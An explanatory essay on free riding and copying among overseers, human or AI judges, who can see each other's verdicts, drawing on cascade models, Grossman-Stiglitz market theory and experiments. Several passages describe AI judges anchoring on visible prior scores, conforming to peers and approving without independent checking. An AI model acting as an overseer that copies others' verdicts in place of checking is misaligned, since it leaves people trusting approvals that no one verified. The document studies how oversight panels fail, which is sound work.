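# Free riding on verification when several overseers can see each other's verdicts

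## Why several overseers are used, and what can go wrong when they see each other

Free riding on verification means checking less because one already benefits from others' checking. It can happen whenever several overseers (people or AI systems that judge whether an answer or action is acceptable) work on the same case. It becomes more tempting when they can see each other's verdicts.

Suppose an AI system answers a pharmacist's question about a dose, and a panel of three judges, who may be people or language models, reviews the answer. To check it properly, a judge has to find the product leaflet, redo the calculation and compare the two. When the third judge opens the case, the other two have already approved the answer, but the screen doesn't show whether both of them checked it carefully, only one did, or neither did. If the third judge also approves without opening the leaflet, the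 pharmacist receives an answer with three approvals, though perhaps only one judge checked it.

### What a panel adds

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes how hospitals have two radiologists read the same mammogram and two nurses work out the same dose. Similarly, the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test for AI models, has three language models vote on each point of an answer and takes the majority, so that one unusually strict judge cannot decide the result alone.

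Several checkers can catch more faults than one. Suppose one checker catches 70% of faults and misses 30%. If a second checker is equally good and misses faults independently of the first, both miss the same fault only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the pair catches 91%. A third raises the figure to 97.3%. These figures assume that an answer is stopped if any one checker flags it, a rule that also increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound answers, three independent checkers together reject about 14%.

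Panels that vote gain more slowly from added members. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a right majority 78% of the time, and five produce one 84% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the general result in 1785. His jury theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), requires that every voter have the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the votes be independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the panel grows. Independence means that knowing one judge got a case wrong doesn't help predict whether another did.

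Copying quickly reduces these gains. In one classical model, voters copy an opinion leader with some fixed probability. If each later 70% checker copies the first checker's verdict half the time, two checkers catch 80.5% of faults instead of 91%, and three catch 87% instead of 97.3%. If the later checkers always copy, the panel catches 70% however large it is.

Even without copying, real panels are less accurate than panels of fully independent raters would be. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Five fully independent raters of the same quality would have reached about 90%. The workers rated alone, so none of the gap came from seeing each other's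 verdicts. The same hard sentences probably misled many of them.

### How verdicts become visible

The simplest way for one overseer to see another's verdict is sequential review, where one hands the case to the next. Some clinics pass the first reader's findings to the second, while others keep the second reader blind to them. Cymek points out that in mammography and baggage screening, the first reader marks a spot on the image, so the second can look mainly at that spot and give the rest less attention.

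A running tally also reveals verdicts, but in less detail. In an AI judge's prompt, it can be a stray line such as "most evaluators agree". *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) treats such lines as a source of bias that the judge should ignore. Discussion before a vote also reveals verdicts, usually with reasons attached. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion can be expected to make votes less independent but usually also to make each voter more competent.

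Overseers can also see earlier verdicts by accident. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an old score can remain in an AI judge's prompt. The score may be a tag on a revised draft, a label from an earlier stage of the pipeline, or the result of the judge's own previous round. Designers of these systems often assume that each judgment is independent of earlier ones.

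The information shown with a verdict also matters. When Jain and colleagues showed raters an AI assistant's labels and confidence, the raters relied on the assistant too much. They did not do so when shown only search results and evidence.

### Five causes of agreement

Suppose the third judge approves, as the first two did. At least five different things could have happened, and we cannot tell which from the vote alone.

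A judge who can see the other verdicts may check less, or not at all. If the judge does this after weighing the effort against the benefit, it is free riding. Psychologists study a broader pattern called social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others are doing it with them. According to Cymek, loafing grows when nobody can identify individual contributions, when a partner performs well and when the contributions duplicate each other. Many panels meet these conditions. It is not settled whether people know they are loafing. Diffusion of responsibility is closely related: the judge notices something odd but lets it pass, because raising it seems like someone else's job.

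A judge can also do the whole check and then, for good reasons, vote against its result. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a third decider who sees two approvals. Each decider has a private signal, which is evidence with a known chance of being right, and sees earlier choices but not the signals behind them. The first approval reveals a favourable signal. The second probably does too, although that decider may have had an unfavourable signal, found the evidence evenly balanced and tossed a coin. If signals are right 70% of the time, and good and bad answers are equally common, a third decider with an unfavourable signal should still put the chance that the answer is good at about 57%. She therefore approves, and the panel never learns what her check found. Because she would also have approved on a favourable signal, the fourth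 decider learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position as she was, which is called an informational cascade.

Anchoring requires no reasoning about what other people know. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. They estimated 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested for a similar effect in eight older AI models, which graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random prior score below the pass mark. Seven of the eight judges graded lower than they did without this information, and the most affected judge's grades fell by 0.7 points. The judges weren't told that the score was random, so part of the shift could be a reasonable response to what looked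 like a real grade. But a warning to disregard the information did not reduce the shift in the one model and task where the team tried it, which looks more like anchoring.

Judges may also feel pressure to conform, and go along in public with a verdict they privately disagree with. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments of the 1950s, actors gave plainly wrong answers about the length of a line before the real participant spoke. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the test with five actors per group and found errors in 33% of answers, falling to 25% when right answers earned money. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, cite an experiment that compared spoken with private answers. People followed the group's error on 43% of trials in public and 12.5% in private, against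 1% with no group. Most of the effect in that experiment was compliance, a change in what people said, and the smaller private part was acceptance, a change in what they believed.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to vote on which fruit to display in a room, a question with no right answer. Four of the models sided with their peers more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous, which resembles social pressure. However, Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that most of what benchmarks count as conformity remains when the peers are removed. They inserted a wrong answer, repeated six times, between two readings of the same question. With no speaker named, six small open models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers. This rose to 79.4% when the wrong answer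 was attributed to a panel of experts, and was 10.3% when the models were only asked to double-check. The models may have read the unattributed text as evidence, so the result does not prove anchoring. It suggests that an AI judge that follows two visible approvals is responding largely to the text, with social pressure adding a smaller effect.

With the last cause, judges can fail together even if they never see each other, because they share misleading evidence, a method, or a noisy room. A secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other but doesn't remove these common causes. The resulting correlated errors are large among AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine are worth about two.

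Telling the five causes apart requires measuring each overseer's effort, private belief, public verdict and accuracy against a known truth, both when overseers can see each other's verdicts and when they can't. The table shows the pattern to expect when one cause acts alone, but in practice the causes mix.

| Cause | Effort once verdicts are visible | Private belief | Public verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
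| Reduced checking | Falls | Rests mainly on others' verdicts | Follows the others | Later overseers miss what the first one missed |
| Rational copying after a check | Stays the same | Moves as far as the others' reliability warrants | Follows the others | Each overseer does well, but the panel learns little from extra votes |
| Anchoring | Stays the same | Moves even towards a random number | Moves with the belief | Falls when the anchor is misleading |
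| Pressure to conform | Stays the same | Stays the same | Follows the others when they are watching | Public verdicts are worse than private beliefs when the group is wrong |
| Correlated errors | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | The panel falls short of the independent sum even when blinded |

Private belief is hard to interpret unless the experimenter knows how reliable the other verdicts are. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) therefore fixes their accuracy. In its legal task, an AI model receives one clue that is right 55% of the time and sees the verdicts of up to three experts, each also right 55% of the time. If two experts who judged independently contradict the clue, the model should side with them at 55% confidence. Much higher confidence means it gives their verdicts too much weight.

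Agreement among overseers does not show that they are accurate, so their verdicts need to be checked against an outside standard. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges that predicted the results of A/B tests agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

### Two incentives to free ride

The five causes describe what an overseer did. They don't explain why an overseer would choose to check less, and two incentives for doing so are easily confused.

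One incentive to free ride comes from the shared outcome. Everyone benefits if the panel gets the answer right, but each member has to put in the effort of her own check. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) draws the standard conclusion that the information members gather is a public good, so they gather too little of it. A member's check is useful only if she is pivotal, that is, if her vote changes the decision. If the other members are each right 70% of the time, independently, they split evenly 42% of the time on a three-member panel but only 14% of the time on a nine-member panel. This incentive exists even if members can't see each other's verdicts.

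The other comes from seeing earlier verdicts. A judge who earns a bonus for her own accuracy and does not care about the panel gains less from checking when she sees two approvals than when she sees no verdicts, because the approvals already give her a decent guess. In the cascade described above, checking adds nothing because she will approve whichever way her signal points, so it is not worth even a little effort.

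Hiding the verdicts prevents judges from copying each other, but they still share the outcome and can leave the checking to others. Paying each judge for her own accuracy weakens that second problem, but if she can see the other verdicts, she can still earn the bonus by copying them. The incentive to check also depends on the voting rule. In the pharmacy case, two judges have already approved the answer. If two votes out of three decide, the third judge cannot change the result and has no reason to open the leaflet for the panel's sake. If a single objection blocks the answer, her vote can still change the result, so the shared outcome gives her a reason to check even though the two approvals tempt her not to.

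Less checking is sometimes acceptable. *Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) models a two-round vote in which a small group votes first, with rewards that depend on the vote count, and everyone else sees the result before voting. By design, only the first group gathers information and the rest ratify its choice. With suitable rewards, a few well-informed people can decide well without others gathering the same information. The danger is that a panel will count the ratifying votes as further checks.

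### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models assume that overseers weigh the benefit of checking against the effort. Under that assumption, they can show when an overseer would stop checking and how that would affect the panel's accuracy. Laboratory experiments can test the assumption, because the experimenter sets the accuracy and price of a signal and sees who buys it. Inspection experiments record effort directly, for example as time spent and area searched, but most use simulated tasks.

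Records from working systems have real cases and real stakes, but they usually lack a measure of effort. Cymek notes that the studies of double reading in mammography neither measured effort directly nor separated first readers from second readers, so loafing is only one possible explanation where two readers did no better than one.

In experiments, the same AI model can judge the same case with and without the earlier verdict, and with no memory of having seen the case before, which is nearly impossible with people. Effort is harder to measure in a model. The length of its reasoning and the number of searches it runs are at best proxies, and a model may write a long justification for an answer that it took from the prompt. Studies of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, address the narrower question of how much a judge still finds out for itself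 once others have laid out the arguments.

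## Market theory: if the price reveals everything, nobody pays to find out

In a financial market, the visible verdict is a price. An investor who spends a week studying a company and decides that its shares are cheap will buy some, which pushes the price up. Everyone else can see the new price without doing the week's work. If it has risen exactly as far as her findings justify, the others know as much as she does, and she has paid for research that gave her no advantage. Next time she will probably skip it. But if every investor skips the research, the price reflects none, and a week of study would pay well again.

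Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, built an exactly solvable model of how many people will pay for information when they could read most of it off the price for free.

### How the model works

Traders divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one. To keep the formulas short, suppose the safe asset just returns the money put into it. One unit of the risky asset pays

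u = θ + ε

Here θ is the part of the payoff that research can uncover, and ε is the part nobody can foresee. The two are independent and normally distributed. Before trading, each trader decides whether to pay a cost c to learn θ. A share λ of traders pay, and they all learn the same θ. All traders have the same risk aversion, a, and each is too small to move the price alone.

At a price P, a trader who knows θ wants (θ − P)/(a·Var(ε)) units, where Var means variance. She buys more when the price is further below θ, and less when luck plays a larger part or she is more averse to risk. A trader who did not pay sees only the current price, but she knows from many past prices and payoffs how the two are related. Her demand, D(P), therefore depends on the price alone.

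The supply of the asset per trader, x, varies at random, and traders who did not pay cannot see it. The price settles where demand equals supply:

λ(θ − P)/(a·Var(ε)) + (1 − λ)·D(P) = x

A trader who sees P can work out everything in this equation except θ and x. Rearranging it gives her one combination of the two, and Grossman and Stiglitz show that seeing the price is exactly as good as seeing

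w = θ − (a·Var(ε)/λ)·(x − E[x])

where E[x] is the average supply. In other words, the price is a blurred reading of θ. A high price may mean that the informed traders know something good, or only that few units were for sale. The blur has variance (a·Var(ε)/λ)²·Var(x), so it shrinks when more traders pay and when supply is steadier.

What remains is to find out how many traders pay. Someone who pays faces only the variance due to luck, Var(u|θ), which equals Var(ε). Someone who relies on the price faces the larger variance Var(u|w). With the kind of risk aversion that Grossman and Stiglitz assume, in which a trader's bets do not depend on her wealth, learning θ is worth

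ln[Var(u|w)/Var(u|θ)]/(2a)

in money. If this is more than c, more traders pay, the price becomes clearer and the value of paying falls. If it is less than c, some stop paying. When some traders pay and others don't, the two groups must do equally well, which requires

Var(u|w)/Var(u|θ) = e^(2ac)

### Less noise, fewer people paying

Suppose that a = 1, c = 0.1 and both θ and ε have variance 1. The right-hand side is then e^0.2, or about 1.221. Luck (ε) accounts for 1 of that, so θ must still have a variance of 0.221 for those who did not pay, after they see the price. This happens when the blur has a variance of about 0.284, because 0.284/1.284 = 0.221. With these numbers, the blur's variance is Var(x)/λ², so λ is 0.2/√0.284, or about 0.375, if the supply variance is 0.04, and about 0.19 if it is 0.01.

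| Supply variance | Cost of learning θ | Share who pay | Squared correlation of price with θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

In the first two rows, cutting the supply variance to a quarter halves the share of traders who pay but leaves the price exactly as informative as before. If 37.5% of traders kept paying after the variance fell, the price would reveal so much that learning θ would be worth only about 0.032, a third of what it costs. Traders would then stop paying until the price revealed little enough for learning θ to be worth 0.1 again. The third row shows that cheaper research does make the price more informative.

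If supply doesn't vary, the market has no equilibrium at a cost of 0.1. As soon as any share of traders pays, however small, the price reveals θ exactly and paying is worth nothing. If nobody pays, the price contains no information about θ, and learning it is worth about 0.347 in this example. Each trader therefore wants to pay when nobody else does and to stop once anyone does, so no value of λ is stable. The same thing happens at any positive cost below 0.347. Above that, the market has an equilibrium in which nobody pays.

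Grossman and Stiglitz find a similar breakdown when research removes all uncertainty about the payoff. Informed traders then bet so heavily on what they know that the price again reveals it. They conclude that a price cannot reflect everything that costly research could find, since the people who did the research would earn nothing for it.

### Where the noise comes from

Random supply stands in for noise traders, whom Black (1986) described in *Noise* as people who trade on noise as if it were information, or who simply like trading. He thought there would be very little trade in individual shares without them, because a person with real knowledge about a company would realise that anyone taking the other side of the deal probably had knowledge too, and that one of them had to be wrong. Noise traders are willing to trade anyway, and the money they lose on average pays for other people's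 research.

Noise also hides informed traders. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a single insider who knows what an asset will be worth. Dealers set the price after seeing only the total of her order and the noise traders' random orders. Suppose the asset's value and the random orders each have a standard deviation of 1, and the insider learns the asset is worth 2 more than expected. Her best order is 2 units. On average this raises the price by 1, half the distance to the true value, so she makes 1 per unit, or 2 in total. If the random orders are twice as large, she can order 4 units. The price still rises by 1 on average, so her profit doubles to 4.

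In Kyle's model with a single round of trading, more noise makes knowledge more profitable without making the price less accurate. Black instead expected more noise to attract more research but still make prices less accurate, because informed traders avoid large, risky bets and can never be sure that the price doesn't already reflect what they know. He acknowledged that this conclusion was specific to his own model.

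The disagreement depends on how far informed people can respond. Kyle's insider does not mind risk, and Kyle notes that his result would disappear if she did. In the Grossman-Stiglitz model, each trader is cautious, but more traders start paying for information as noise increases, which offsets the noise until everyone is paying. In the example above, that happens once the supply variance reaches about 0.284, and any further noise makes the price less informative. A panel of three overseers has at most three who could start checking, while a market may have thousands of people who could start doing research.

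Noise also has an effect that discourages research. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, consider two assets that pay the same certain dividend. One always sells for 1. The other exists in a fixed quantity, and noise traders misjudge its future price by an amount that changes unpredictably. Rational investors know that it is worth 1 too, but they have to sell after one period and can't predict what the next generation of buyers will pay.

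Suppose the interest rate is 5%, half of the traders are noise traders, their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model's measure of risk aversion is 1. The pricing formula of De Long and colleagues then gives an average price of about 0.91. Every rational investor knows that the asset is priced about 9% below its value, but they don't buy enough to close the gap, because the price could fall further before they have to sell and they would lose money despite being right about the value.

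### Reading a tally as a price

A running tally of verdicts works on a panel much as the price does in a market. It sums up what earlier overseers concluded, and a later overseer can read it with almost no effort. Verdicts that overseers give without checking are like noise in the price. They make the tally less reliable, so the next overseer has more reason to check.

This effect can be large. Suppose that good and bad answers are equally common, that a check points to the truth 70% of the time, and that a third judge earns a bonus for her own accuracy. If she sees no other verdicts, checking raises her chance of being right from 50% to 70%. If she sees approvals from two judges who did not see each other's verdicts, and she knows that both checked, she can approve without checking and be right 84% of the time. Her own check then adds nothing, as in a cascade. But if each of the other two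 checked only one time in four and otherwise tossed a coin, following their approvals makes her right only 60% of the time, and checking again improves her accuracy, this time by ten percentage points.

A panel doesn't need to add coin tosses for this reason, because it can hide the tally and restore the full twenty points without collecting any worthless verdicts. A market needs noise to keep research profitable because it can't work without a visible price. Unchecked verdicts are also rarely as random as coin tosses. Many are routine approvals or copies of earlier verdicts, and a judge who can't tell them from real checks will trust the tally too much. Her decision to check depends more on how much effort she believes the other judges made than on how much they actually made.

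Reviewers, like investors, risk being right too early. Suppose a platform rates its reviewers every month by how often they agree with the majority, but the truth about an answer emerges only a year later. A reviewer who checks, finds a fault and dissents may lose her rating, and perhaps her work, long before she is proved right. Paying reviewers for agreement creates the same risk. The investors in De Long and colleagues' model already know what the asset is worth and only hesitate to act on it. A reviewer in this position has less reason to check at all, because she could not safely act on what she found.

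The analogy is weakest on rewards. A trader makes money by being right only when others are wrong, because otherwise the price is already correct. Most overseers have no such incentive. A salaried reviewer gets the same pay whether she catches a fault that two colleagues missed or approves the answer after them. She can earn even a bonus for accuracy by copying their verdicts. A bounty for finding faults that everyone else had passed would give her an incentive much closer to a trader's.

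The model's most reassuring result depends on private profit. When a price becomes less informative, traders can profit from research, so they do more of it and the price becomes more informative again. An overseer on a flat fee gains nothing by checking more when a panel's verdicts become less reliable, so there is no reason to expect the amount of checking to correct itself in the same way.

Traders in the model have also seen enough prices and payoffs to know how far to trust a price. An overseer who never learns which answers were correct can't work out how far to trust two approvals. A trader's confidence affects the price too, because she can buy ten units on a hunch and a thousand when she is certain. A tally of approvals and rejections doesn't record confidence, which is one reason a sequence of votes can end in an informational cascade.

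Finally, all the traders who pay for information in the Grossman-Stiglitz model learn the same thing. A second informed trader adds weight to the first one's findings but no new evidence. On a panel, a second check may catch what the first one missed, so the panel can lose more when someone skips it. Grossman and Stiglitz also left open how much research would be best for society. If a trader's research only moves profit from one person to another, doing less research may cause little harm, whereas a missed error in a drug dose harms the patient.

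### Markets in the laboratory

In *Market for Information*, Sunder (1992) ran experimental asset markets and sold traders information about the asset's uncertain dividend. When he auctioned it to a fixed number of the highest bidders, the price of the information fell close to zero, apparently because bidders learned that they could wait and infer the dividend from the asset's price. When he charged a fixed price instead, the number of buyers adjusted until they could recover what they had paid. Both results are close to what the theory predicts.

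Whether people pay for information depends heavily on how easily they can read the price. Copeland and Friedman (1992) also auctioned information before trading, in a simple market and in a more complex one. *Information acquisition in an experimental asset market* (Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2008) reports that traders could easily infer what others knew in the simple market but not in the complex one, where the information sold for a positive price that matched its value in trading.

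Middeldorp and Rosenkranz ran a complex experimental market at Utrecht University, with six sessions of 25 periods and 16 to 20 traders in each, nearly all of them students. The asset paid 200 units of experimental money on average, with a standard deviation of 70. Everyone received a free public hint about the payout. Traders started with an endowment worth about 20,000 units and could also buy a private hint, with a typical error of 40, for 120 units. Each trader's private hint was different, as in Diamond's 1985 model, which extends the work of Grossman and Stiglitz. Traders had 15 seconds to decide whether to buy the hint and then 150 seconds to trade.

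The theory predicted that between 0.5% and 0.7% of traders would buy the private hint, which in a room of twenty means nobody. On average 35.5% did, and in some periods as many as 87.5%. As predicted, though, traders bought fewer private hints when the public hint was more precise and when trading volume was high. The two researchers take the effect of volume as a sign that the market was conveying more information.

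Much of the gap arises because Diamond's model assumes infinitely many traders, which no laboratory could provide. With that many traders, even a tiny share of buyers supplies enough separate hints to make the price almost perfect. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz calculate that a real market would need more than 900,000 traders to contain that much information. They also suspect that people are worse at reading prices than the model assumes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would behave if the free information were good, but it suggests that a formula that assumes infinitely many traders will overstate free riding in a small group.

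Other experiments found that people bought more information than was good for them. In *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets* by Page and Siemroth (2017), traders who bought information lost money on average after paying for it, and they did not learn to buy less over time. Traders with less experience of financial markets tended to buy more. The extra information brought prices closer to the asset's true value, so the buyers were in effect paying to make prices more accurate for everyone. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2018), in *Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition*, varied the cost of information over six treatments. Buyers traded better than other people but did not earn enough to cover the cost. Prices in these markets, however, failed to combine what different traders could have found out.

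These results are only mildly encouraging for panels. People sometimes pay for information when in theory they should free ride, but only in markets where it is hard to tell what others know. Two approvals on a screen are much easier to read than a moving price, so in that respect a visible tally is closer to Copeland and Friedman's simple market than to their complex one.

Another way to preserve the incentive is to keep trades private. In *Costly Information Acquisition in Decentralized Markets* (2017), Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Yang paired buyers with sellers at random and showed no price to the whole room. Two people who traded with each other also received each other's information. The five sessions had 14 to 18 participants each. Before trading, those without information could bid for a sample of nine coloured balls, which hinted at what the asset would pay. They had $2 to spend and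 bid $1.24 on average. Bids had fallen to zero in Sunder's auctions but did not here, though the two experiments differed in more than the privacy of trades.

The traders also bid less for information when more of the others had it, averaging $1.32 when few participants were informed and $1.08 when most were. The theory behind the experiment predicted the opposite, because where trades are private, other people's research should make one's own more valuable. The drop in bids was modest, but it looks more like free riding. Informed traders earned about $1.65 more from trading than uninformed ones, but the difference was no longer detectable after subtracting what they had paid for the information. The same break-even condition determines λ in the Grossman-Stiglitz model.

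An official verdict can itself change how much others check. Friedman, Gu and Zheng (2025), in *Information, Asset Price Volatility, and Liquidity*, cite an experiment by Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues (2021) in which a free public signal led traders to buy less private information, and prices then reflected the available information less well. Free information does not always reduce such buying. Friedman and colleagues publicly announced the chance that a bond would default and sold private information about how much investors would recover if it did. Traders bought more of this information when the announced risk was higher, because the recovery rate then mattered more. On a panel, an earlier verdict of "probably faulty, cause unknown" might likewise prompt more checking, whereas a plain approval would discourage it.

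Friedman and colleagues also compared three market formats, which comes close to varying how much traders see of each other. In the first, each person traded without a price that reflected what others knew. In the second, a single shared price combined everyone's orders. In the third, traders watched each other's bids and deals live. As the formats became more competitive, traders became more polarised in how much information they bought. A panel with visible verdicts could divide in the same way, with a few members doing most of the checking and the rest relying on them. But competition and visibility increased together across the formats, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

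## Theory of judges who decide one after another

Judges on a panel often decide in turn, and each sees only a list of earlier approvals and rejections, whereas traders share a price that moves a little with every order. In 1992 two papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that such a list can stop becoming more informative after a few entries, even if every judge is rational and wants to be right. In those models, judges get their evidence without effort or expense. If they have to work or pay for it, the list can stop becoming more informative after the first entry.

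In a simple model, nine judges review the same answer in a fixed order. The answer is equally likely to be good or bad. A check is right 80% of the time, and different judges' checks err independently. Each judge sees every earlier verdict but not the evidence behind it. She earns 1 if her own verdict is right and nothing if it is wrong, whatever the panel decides.

### Cascades when checking is free

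Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, retells Banerjee's illustration. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and everyone knows there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B and one has evidence for A, but that one happens to arrive first and picks A. The second person infers that the first had evidence for A, which cancels her own evidence for B, so she falls back on the 51% and also picks A. Nobody can infer her evidence from her choice, so everyone after her faces the same problem and all hundred eat at A, although their combined evidence overwhelmingly favors B.

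The informational cascade described earlier, in which a third judge follows two approvals whatever her own check shows, comes from the model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. Later in the sequence, too, a cascade starts as soon as approvals or rejections lead by two. Until then, each judge votes according to her own check, or tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced.

With 80% checks, the first two verdicts agree 84% of the time, so the cascade usually starts with the third judge. On average only 2.4 judges vote before it starts. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the chance that a cascade settles on the right answer, for checks of accuracy p, as

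p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which is about 86% for p = 0.8. Nine judges who voted without seeing each other would produce a right majority 98% of the time. All nine judges check in both cases, but when verdicts are visible most of the results never reach the record.

A unanimous panel can be easy to overturn in this model, because a long run of approvals is no stronger evidence than the first two, which together make the odds 6 to 1 that the answer is good. If someone then publishes one more check that is 80% accurate and contradicts the run, the odds fall to 3 to 2, and the next judge will again vote according to her own evidence.

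The order of voting matters too. If the first judge's check is 90% accurate and the others' are 80% accurate, everyone else copies the first judge, and the panel is right 90% of the time however many judges it has. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior.

Cascades depend on coarse verdicts. If each judge reported an exact probability and was rewarded more the closer it was to the truth, later judges could work out what every check had found. But a few extra grades don't always help. Suppose judges are penalized by the square of their error on a scale from 0 to 1, and a panel that allowed only 0 and 1 adds a middle grade of 0.5. A first judge whose check is right 70% of the time expects a penalty of 0.25 if she chooses the middle and 0.30 if she follows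 her evidence. She therefore chooses the middle, and the later judges learn nothing from her and do the same. With five grades, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Fine grades also fail to prevent cascades if only an exact answer is rewarded. In Banerjee's model, people may choose any number between 0 and 1, but a near miss earns no reward, so they copy a number that might be exactly right.

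Cascades also depend on evidence having limited strength. A check that is right 80% of the time can never shift the odds by more than a factor of four. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that if free checks occasionally produce arbitrarily strong evidence, a wrong run of verdicts eventually ends. This may take very long, because a longer run needs stronger evidence to break it. Vives describes a similar slowdown among people who predict a number and see only a blurred average of earlier predictions. They need about a thousand more rounds to reach a precision that would take about ten more without the blur.

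### One check for nine verdicts

Now suppose that checking has a cost. The first judge would be right half the time by guessing and 80% of the time by checking, so a check is worth 0.30 to her, and she checks if it costs less than that.

The second judge sees that the first approved. If she copies that verdict, she is right 80% of the time. If she checks, her result agrees with the first verdict 68% of the time, and she approves, as she would have done without checking. The other 32% of the time, her result contradicts the first verdict, and she has an even chance of being right whichever way she votes. Her overall chance of being right is therefore 80% whether or not she checks, so she won't check if it takes even a little effort.

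The third judge understands this, so he treats the second approval as a copy and is in the same position as the second judge was. When nine judges can see earlier verdicts, only one of them checks, all nine give the same verdict, and they are right 80% of the time. When the verdicts are hidden, a check is worth 0.30 to each judge, so all nine check as long as a check costs less than that. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, but this takes nine checks instead of one.

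The second judge still gains from a more accurate check. If hers is 90% accurate, she should follow it even against the first verdict, and she gains 0.10. A conclusive check would gain her 0.20, the first verdict's full chance of being wrong. Her better check can also give the third judge a reason to do his own, provided he sees both verdicts and knows how accurate each was. If they agree, he copies them. If they disagree, which happens 26% of the time, the second verdict has only a 69% chance of being right, so an ordinary 80% check is worth about 0.11 to him.

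Copying can make later judges less accurate than they would have been alone, as Bikhchandani and colleagues show for observers who see earlier choices imperfectly. Suppose a faulty summary misreports the first verdict 5% of the time and a check costs 0.05. A second judge who follows the summary is right 77% of the time. Checking would raise that to 80%, but the extra 0.03 doesn't cover the cost, so she copies. Later judges who see the same summary also copy. They are better off because they avoid the cost of checking, but anyone who relies on their verdicts is worse off.

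Both 1992 papers noted that it helps if some early deciders cannot see the others' decisions. Most of the benefit comes from blinding the first few judges. If the first five of the nine judges work blinded and the other four then see the tally, the panel makes five checks and is right 94% of the time.

### When judges keep checking

The nine judges stop after one check because all their checks are equally accurate and have only two possible results. Economists have asked more generally whether a very long line of judges would eventually find the truth if each had to spend effort or money to get evidence.

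Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, study people who predict a number rather than approve or reject. Each sees a blurred average of past predictions and decides how precise a signal to buy. Precision here is one divided by the variance of the error. If the public record has precision τ and a person buys extra precision ρ at cost C(ρ), she chooses ρ to minimise

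1/(τ + ρ) + C(ρ)

The first term is her expected squared error. The first small amount of extra precision reduces it at a rate of 1/τ², so she buys nothing once 1/τ² is no larger than C′(0), the cost per unit of that first small amount. If C′(0) is 0.01, people stop when the public precision reaches 10, with a typical error of about 0.32. If C′(0) is a hundred times smaller, they stop at a precision of 100, with a typical error of 0.1. Learning continues for ever only if C′(0) is zero, and even then people buy less as the record improves. Burguet and Vives also find that people buy less information than would be best for everyone, and that a better initial public record can leave them worse off in the long run because it discourages buying.

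*Social Learning with Costly Search* (Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2016) models people who each see which options earlier people chose and can search to learn exactly how good an option is. Search costs are private and vary from person to person. Late deciders almost always choose the best option if and only if some people have search costs arbitrarily close to zero.

A version of the nine-judge example shows why differences in cost help. Suppose the first judge has an 80% check, and half of the later judges own a tool that settles the question at a cost of 0.05. Any check costs the rest too much to use, and nobody can see who owns the tool. The tool is worth 0.20 to a second judge who owns it, so she uses it. If the second judge's verdict agrees with the first, the third judge can't tell whether she used the tool or copied, but the chance that the answer is good has risen from 80% to 89%. The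 tool is now worth 0.11. After three matching verdicts it is worth 0.06, and after four it is worth 0.03, which is less than it costs, so checking stops.

A wrong first verdict survives three chances of discovery only one time in eight, so the panel is right 97.5% of the time. Any dissent settles the verdict, because only a judge who had used the tool would dissent. If the tool were free, errors would halve with each further judge. Errors fall more slowly when costs are spread out and only a few people have costs near zero. Mueller-Frank and Pai find that, with two options, the chance of a late mistake falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of people who have already chosen.

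Ali (2018), in *Herding with costly information*, gives the most general conditions for learning to continue. In his model, a judge acquires costly evidence only if it could change what she does. He calls a decision responsive if any change in belief changes the best action, as when a judge reports an exact probability. When decisions are responsive, learning continues as long as some judges can get some evidence, however weak, at almost no cost.

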